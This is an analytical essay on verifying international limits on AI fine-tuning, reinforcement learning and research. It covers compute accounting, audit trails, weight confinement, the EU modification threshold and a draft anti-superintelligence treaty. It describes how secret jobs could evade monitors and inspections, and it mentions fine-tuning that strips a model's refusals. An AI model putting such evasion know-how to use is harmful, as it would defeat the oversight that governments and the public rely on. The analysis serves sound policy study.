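Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 405-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, about as much text as a thousand books. The training formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1/150,000 of the compute used to pre-train the model. A pod of 128 H100s could finish in a little over an hour. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 chips, the 5% of chip time left unexplained in one month would be enough for about 2,100 such jobs.

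Reinforcement learning can be far larger. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program scores them. The attempts are ordinary inference, and only the weight updates that follow are training in the narrow sense.

Inference's share of the work depends on whether one counts arithmetic or chip time. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on everything the model writes. But generation takes more chip time per token than training does. Meta's figures for its 405-billion-parameter model imply that each H100 could train on about 170 tokens per second but generate only about 63. Developers may also discard many of the model's attempts without training on them, which would raise inference's share further. The table gives a rough calculation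 from these figures.

| Share of the generated text that the developer trains on | Generation's share of the FLOP | Generation's share of the chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 25% | about 73% |
| One tenth | 77% | about 96% |

The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning are text, so sending them takes only a few bytes per token. The chips that change the weights still have to exchange gradients, and the chips that generate text need a new copy of the weights from time to time. But most of the chips in a large reinforcement-learning run could spend nearly all their time generating text, which looks like serving customers.

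### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning?

In 2024, Heim and Koessler could leave fine-tuning out of the total because it added only about 1%. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the new kind of reinforcement learning was "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described this spending as generally small, especially compared with pre-training.

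According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, but OpenAI quietly retired it. Leading developers turned instead to large amounts of reinforcement learning on models they had already pre-trained.

The clearest figure for 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports Cursor's disclosure that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pre-training the underlying model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model. Signal to Noise estimates that 80% of the compute for training frontier models now goes to post-training.

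Cursor's disclosure shows that reinforcement learning can exceed half the total, but it is weak evidence about companies that pre-train much larger models of their own. The 80% figure is hard to check because those companies seldom publish the split. The share has probably grown from almost nothing to a large part of the total at some developers, but any particular percentage seems too uncertain to base a treaty on.

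The evidence that this improved capabilities is also stronger than the evidence on how much. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent capability gains to growth in reinforcement learning compute. Digital Applied credits post-training with raising Anthropic's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 80.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 87.6% with Opus 4.7. A comparison of two releases can't rule out other causes, but it is consistent with the earlier case of GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute.

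A reinforcement learning job that used as much compute as pre-training the 405-billion-parameter model would be 150,000 times as large as the fine-tuning job above. One mechanism is unlikely to work equally well for both.

### Which mechanisms still work?

The table compares each mechanism's value here with its value for a limit on large training runs.

| Mechanism | Against a small fine-tuning job | Against large-scale reinforcement learning |
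|---|---|---|
| Excluding some chips | Loses nearly all its value | Loses much of it |
| Interconnect limits | Lose nearly all their value | Lose much of it |
| Power and traffic signatures | Can't tell good data from bad | Can't easily tell it from permitted inference |
| Partial re-running | Cheap for declared jobs, weak against secret ones | Keeps its value but gets harder |
| Compute accounting | Loses nearly all its value | Keeps its value if declared inference is genuine |
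| Audit trails | Become much more important | Become much more important |
| Weight confinement | Becomes more important for closed models | Becomes more important for closed models |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Keep their value, with fewer witnesses | Keep their value |

**Chip exclusion.** Verifiers could exempt small groups of chips from a limit on training because those chips would need years to finish a forbidden run. But post-training can take much less time. Sixteen H100s could finish the fine-tuning job above in under nine hours, and could perform 10²³ FLOP in about five months. Inference-only chips also matter more when the goal is to restrict post-training, because they can generate the attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning, and generating those attempts takes up most of the chip time.

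**Interconnect limits.** A cap on the link between pods does little to stop fine-tuning, because a single pod of 128 chips can fine-tune Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Smaller pods would help somewhat, because training takes more memory than inference. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which is enough for the model's 810 GB of weights but not for an equally large set of gradients as well. However, some fine-tuning methods change only a small part of the model and need much less memory.

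In reinforcement learning, the cap would slow the exchange of gradients and new weights but not the generation of text. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that training might come to consist mostly of generating data for models to learn from, and that interconnect limits wouldn't prevent this. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026), Clymer judged existing prototypes for verifying inference too loose to stop reinforcement learning, but later added that stronger versions are probably workable.

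A job's power and traffic signature reveals little about the data it uses. Scher and Thiergart give "training GPT-2 on different data distributions" as an example of a single approved job. In post-training, the data may be the only difference between a permitted job and a forbidden one. Fine-tuning a model on medical textbooks probably takes about the same power as fine-tuning it on instructions for cyberattacks.

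Signatures could still show that chips reserved for inference hadn't switched to fine-tuning, as long as the sensors recorded continuously. An inspector who took readings once a day could easily miss a job that lasted an hour. In reinforcement learning, the chips that update the weights should be easier to recognise than the chips that generate text, which are far more numerous.

**Partial re-running.** If a developer declares a fine-tuning job, the verifier can examine the data and repeat the whole job, because that takes only about 140 chip-hours in the example. But Shavit's method of catching secret jobs works poorly at this scale. Each chip saves its weights about once every ten days, so a job of 140 chip-hours would leave 0.6 saved copies on average, and more often than not an inspector would find none.

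Post-training starts from a finished model, so the verifier also can't require every run to start from random weights, as it could under a limit on training. Instead, it needs a trustworthy hash of that model and a record of what the developer has already done to it.

To repeat a section of a reinforcement-learning run, the verifier has to reproduce the model's attempts as well as the scores and weight updates. Methods for checking a model's answers during inference may be just as useful for checking these attempts.

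**Compute accounting.** With a post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, the 10,000-chip company could leave only 0.08% of its compute over a year unexplained. Ordinary research makes that standard even less realistic. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs made up a small share of each company's spending on research and development compute. The rest includes experiments, which tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. An honest developer would therefore have many small, irregular jobs to explain, and a forbidden fine-tuning job could look like any of them.

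Accounting works much better against very large reinforcement-learning runs. The same company's unexplained 5% would take nearly six years to match the pre-training compute of the 405-billion-parameter model. But this is only reassuring if the company really ran the inference it declared, since reinforcement learning also uses inference to generate answers. The verifier would have to check a sample of the declared answers before subtracting their compute from the total.

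**Audit trails.** An audit trail is the signed record of changes that Scher and Thiergart suggest for linking a tested model to the one in use. It resembles the version control that programmers use for software. For a rule about post-training, it might work like this:

1. The verifier stores a hash of the approved starting model.
2. Before each modification, the developer commits to the code and data by submitting their hashes.
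3. Afterwards, the developer records the hash of the new model, the hash of the model it came from, and the FLOP used.
4. The verifier repeats some of the modifications on trusted machines.
5. When a model is in use, the verifier checks that its hash matches an approved entry.

For reinforcement learning, the developer couldn't commit to all the data in step 2, but it could commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds.

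The trail can't prevent somebody from secretly modifying a model, because the modified model would have no entry. But that model does nothing until somebody runs it, which gives the verifier a second chance to catch the violation. This is an advantage over a limit on training alone, although the verifier also needs the inference checks.

The trail is reliable only if the equipment that records it is secure. Scher and Thiergart say developers would still have to secure all the hardware, firmware and software. Governments would also have to decide what counts as a small change. The number of altered weights and the FLOP used to alter them are easy to measure, but neither shows how much the model's behavior has changed. A short fine-tuning job that removes a model's refusals could matter more than a much longer one that improves its French.

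**Weight confinement** means keeping a closed model's weights in a few guarded data centres. To modify a model, someone needs its weights or has to ask whoever holds them to do it, so inspectors would know where any modification must take place. The owner could still modify the model there in secret, but would then have to run the result where inspectors are watching or smuggle it out. Confinement no longer works once anyone can download the weights. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them.

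**Interviews and whistleblowers.** An employee can report what a fine-tuning job was for. Scher and Thiergart suggest holding interviews in neutral places, guaranteeing participants' safety, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. A large reinforcement-learning programme probably needs many people to design tasks, write scoring programs and keep the chips running, but a single engineer might manage a small fine-tuning job, leaving nobody else to report it.

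### When is a modified model a new model?

European regulators have already had to distinguish minor modifications from new models, because the provider of a new model takes on legal duties. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

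The threshold varies enormously with the size of the original model:

- For a model that took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, it is 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.
- For the 405-billion-parameter model, it is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 500 times as much.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. For dense models, the rule in effect allows further training on up to a third as many tokens as the original training used. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models the law classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

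According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, an earlier draft used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the final version's threshold is about 4,000 times higher.

This is a sensible way to decide who has to write documentation, but it would make a poor security limit because it gives the largest allowance to whoever modifies the largest models, which are often the most capable. It also leaves out the companies that do the most post-training, because further training by the original developer, however extensive, never creates a new model (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025.

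Its rules for counting compute are more useful to treaty drafters. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the cumulative total. If somebody combines two models, the compute used to train both counts. But the rules let developers leave out the compute used to train models that only score another model's attempts, or a larger model whose outputs they use for distillation. A treaty might need to include both, since each can contribute a lot to the finished model's capabilities.

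The Commission also accepts estimates that are within 30% of the true figure. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that margin is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or thirty times a post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

### Three ways to write the limit

A treaty could cap each modification separately, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. This is the easiest rule to apply, because the verifier can judge each job without knowing the model's history. But several small modifications can together use more compute than the cap allows for one. If the cap is 10²³ FLOP, for example, three updates of 4 × 10²², 5 × 10²² and 3 × 10²² FLOP are each legal, although they total 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

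A cap on the cumulative total would catch the third update. The verifier would need the audit trail to add up every change since a fixed starting date. The cap would restrict ordinary maintenance as well as dangerous improvements. A developer that kept updating a model to fix errors would use up its allowance after about 400 jobs like the fine-tuning example. Governments could let the developer apply for more, but somebody would then have to judge whether each update was safe.

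Both caps exempt small jobs, so neither would prevent someone from teaching a capable model a dangerous skill with a few hours of fine-tuning. To prevent that, governments would need to ban certain kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. They could write the rule as a list of forbidden data and methods or, more strictly, as a list of permitted ones. Scher and colleagues choose a list of permitted methods, and would have inspectors read the training code of all but the smallest runs before approving them. Such a list is easier to enforce because inspectors only have to check whether a new technique is on it, not judge whether the technique is dangerous.

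Verifying a ban on certain kinds of training depends almost entirely on re-running the training, inspecting code and human sources, because measurements from outside the chip reveal too little about the data. This would work reasonably well for jobs that developers have to declare. For secret jobs, there is no natural size below which a job can be ignored, since even one that takes a single chip for an afternoon could violate the ban.

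## Agreements that combine several goals

A state that accepts only one of these limits can still do whatever the others would forbid, so a serious agreement would probably combine several. Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty of this kind, with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead it, and it aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft is a good test of sorting mechanisms by policy goal because it sets specific numbers and states what happens to chips that no mechanism can check.

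### The limits on training

Articles II and IV set three thresholds for a single run:

- 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model. Larger runs are illegal.
- 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Larger runs are illegal.
- 10²² FLOP for any training. Larger runs need approval in advance.

Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues were thinking of downloadable models, which governments can't recall but might be able to stop anyone from improving much.

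The threshold for banning new models is deliberately low, to allow for some improvement in algorithms. It would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships they already owned. Developers also couldn't make a run look smaller by using less precise arithmetic, because an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

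Before a run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors check the code against the list of permitted methods, and the developer must show them all of its training data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, so either country can block a medium-sized run in any member state. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

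### From articles to mechanisms

| Article | What it requires | How members would check |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Training stays within the limits | Inspectors read code and data before a run and can ask for copies of the model during it |
| V | Clusters larger than 16 H100s are in declared buildings | Sales records, registers of serial numbers, inspections, whistleblowers |
| VI | New chips go straight to declared buildings | Monitoring from the factory to installation |
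| VII | Declared chips do only permitted work | Inspectors, cameras, power and traffic readings, slow links, re-running |
| VIII and IX | Nobody does restricted research | Interviews, employment records, auditors inside companies |
| X | There are no secret projects | National intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections at short notice |
| XIII | The thresholds still match what models can do | Tests of newly trained models |

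This table covers all three of Scher and Thiergart's policy goals. Articles V and VI locate chips, Articles IV and VII limit training, and Article XIII provides for evaluations, although here governments use the tests mainly to decide when to change the thresholds.

Article V depends on finding the chips quickly. An appendix to the draft gives a rough timetable, which turns out to follow the ban on new models closely:

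| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would register it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

(Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, so these times are about half as long as they would be at the speed in the European Commission's example.) Each cluster comes under supervision at about the time it could finish a forbidden run.

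The timetable fits the post-training limit much worse, because that limit is ten times lower. A hundred H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in 12 days, nearly three months before governments expect to register them. Article V allows only 120 days to find everything, so by the paper's estimate governments would miss the deadline for the smallest clusters.

### Why inference stays legal, and why some chips must stay off

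Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using today's AI, so inspectors first check whether a cluster is running an existing model or training a new one. To keep the two activities separate, the technical body may slow the links between chips, or cap how fast the chips calculate or read from memory. What people ask the model doesn't matter, so inspectors don't have to read prompts or find every running copy, as they would under a rule about how people use AI.

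Banning training while allowing inference is safe only if no existing model is dangerous to run. Scher (2025) said in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, that this approach suited a world in which nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't good enough at AI research for their use to matter much.

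Under Article VII, chips have to stay off if inspectors can't establish that they are doing only permitted work. Without this rule, an operator could escape supervision by running jobs that are hard to check. For example, a company whose chips need fast links and whose software changes every week could accept slower links or let inspectors read each new version of the code. If it refused both, and no other method worked, it would have to switch the chips off.

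The rule also means governments don't have to wait for better technology. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring hardware to take another two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would need constant physical access. As the hardware improves, owners could switch more chips back on or have fewer inspections.

The draft makes a concession to armies and intelligence agencies, whose data centres might get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Governments would probably insist on this, but they would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project in those data centres.

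### Why the draft limits research

Suppose the treaty stopped all large training runs but research carried on as before. If algorithms improved by 3× a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² after a little over four years. A developer could then train it without telling anyone. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, the same reduction would take two years.

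The clusters inspectors have to find would shrink at the same rate. Scher and colleagues say governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which they think would be wrong even if it were possible.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 7, according to an estimate the draft cites. Steady progress of 3× a year would at least give governments time to notice that the treaty was failing, but a sudden jump might not.

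Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on better AI chips, and on training across scattered sites, which could get around interconnect limits. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

### Can anyone verify a limit on research?

In the 2025 talk, Scher called this one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines it in detail and lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for dealing with secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that might do forbidden research, and five for checking what declared chips are doing. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

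Among the methods for checking chips, reading training code seems to carry over best. A small secret group that discovered a better training method would want to use the method at large scale, and nearly all large clusters would be under supervision. Reviewers could notice the new method by comparing the code on those clusters with known techniques. Software might do most of the reading and show people only the suspicious parts.

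Classifiers that read prompts and lists of approved models, both taken from rules about inference, can also be used here. They become important once AI can do research by itself, because much of the forbidden activity is then inference. Drawing up the list of approved models would be hard, though, because nobody can yet prove that a model is unable to do AI research.

Interconnect limits, compute accounting and power readings are much less useful, for the same reasons that they do little against small fine-tuning jobs.

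Even perfect supervision of the declared chips would leave a large gap. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less than the equivalent of 8 H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. That is half the chips the draft treaty lets anyone keep unsupervised and a tenth of the computing that requires approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the world's clusters of that size.

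Secret researchers would still have a harder time than today's companies. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group without a big cluster couldn't be sure its ideas would work at scale. Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

Finding the remaining research depends mostly on information from people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter, few enough to interview. Whistleblowers could also get a share of the penalties. The American securities regulator does this, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This plan is reasonable while research needs human researchers, but Scher expects AI systems to be doing much, perhaps all, of the work by the time any treaty takes effect. AI systems in a secret data centre could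 then both design and run the experiments, leaving far fewer people who could report it.

If intelligence agencies suspect a secret data centre, treaty members can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. However, the treaty's Executive Council must first approve the inspection unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the suspected country no right of refusal, though according to Scher no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. The drafters should probably also deny the suspected country a right of refusal, since the United States and China are the two countries that most need to check each other.

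### Requiring an approved safety case

An agreement could instead allow large training runs if the developer has a good argument that they are safe, known as a safety case. Scher and Thiergart sketch how to verify an agreement that requires all frontier development to follow an approved safety case. A developer might argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted. With more advanced systems, the developer might rely on assurances from AI advisers that people already have reason to trust.

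A case covers only particular uses. If a developer has approval to use a model for its own AI research, it can't let the same model run a pharmaceutical company, even if that would make a lot of money. The developer may also be tempted to skip expensive tests or monitoring. Verification would therefore have to follow the model from training to use:

1. The developer submits a plan that covers the model's design, training data, tests, controls and intended uses. An international body approves or rejects it.
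2. The verifier repeats parts of the training to confirm that the developer followed the plan.
3. The verifier repeats the safety tests, or uses secure hardware to confirm that the developer tested the right model. A tamper-proof log could show that the experiments cited in the case really took place.
4. The developer keeps the weights in a few guarded data centres, where the verifier confirms that every running copy has the promised controls.
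5. Members establish that nobody is carrying out other large development without an approved case.

A developer might promise to leave material about cyberattacks out of its training data and to run a classifier that blocks hacking requests. Without step 2, it could train on the material anyway. Without step 4, it could train the model as promised and then switch off the classifier. Without step 5, it could obey every condition for this model while secretly training another.

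The verifier's main work depends on how the developer argues that the model is safe. If the argument is that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, most of the evidence comes from training and tests. If it relies on controls outside the model, the verifier has to keep monitoring for as long as anyone uses the model.

For step 5, Scher and Thiergart would use the same methods as for a limit on training. So this goal includes a limit on training, with exceptions for approved projects. It also requires overseeing inference, which the draft treaty mostly avoids. Governments that had already built a system for a training limit could use it for step 5, but would have little of what step 4 requires.

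Scher and Thiergart think this would probably work if engineers developed the necessary technology. Until then, inspectors would have to read a lot of code. If frontier development stopped needing so much computing power, step 5 would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well those would work. The international body must also judge safety cases well, since a developer could fully comply with a bad one.

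### What would governments be giving up?

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful future AI and hurt industry and financial markets, but argue that people could keep today's models and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. This is persuasive if the chance is near 10%, but someone who thinks it is one in a million has no reason to agree. The treaty would also face a lot of opposition. In the talk, Scher compared AI with CFCs, which governments banned to protect the ozone layer. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. These figures measure different things, but they give some idea of how much more money is at stake.

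Another objection is that the treaty would give governments too much power. They would know where the chips are and track researchers, and the two leading governments could each veto important decisions. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the research checks to suppress political opponents or legitimate science. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because a group of ten people or fewer could control a superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. This reply, too, persuades only readers who expect somebody to build superintelligence fairly soon.

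The draft gives secrets some protection by having inspectors examine training data under supervision and barring them from taking storage devices away. The approved list of techniques may also help, since code that uses only known methods contains less worth stealing. But the data could still include medical records or trade secrets, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so a third country would have to trust both.

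A country can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the other members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers like these are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb despite sanctions.

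A great power could keep its chips. At the draft's assumed speed, 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about 12 days to perform 10²⁶. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend this to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they use. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips under supervision. They mention that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. That would make leaving the agreement much harder, but few governments would like to depend on a rival's restraint.

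### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

The best-known American commitment of 2026, an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September, is much milder than either of these proposals. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a form of self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls.

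The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. These commitments are all voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

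None of these commitments limits training or lets anyone inspect chips, even though Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, is a signatory. The accord comes closest to the goal of following a safety case, since each company will have standards and an outside auditor to check them. But each company chooses its own auditor, and rival governments have no part in the process.

The United States, China and more than 80 other countries have signed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which is also non-binding. The seven themes MeriTalk lists for it include economic growth, AI for science, and secure and trusted AI, but not chip inspections or limits on training. The G20 countries, again including the United States and China, have also endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which advise governments not to create new AI regulators, whereas the draft treaty would need a new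 international regulator.

Scher and colleagues didn't expect governments to adopt their treaty all at once. In one path they describe, the United States and China start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Next they would warn each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.
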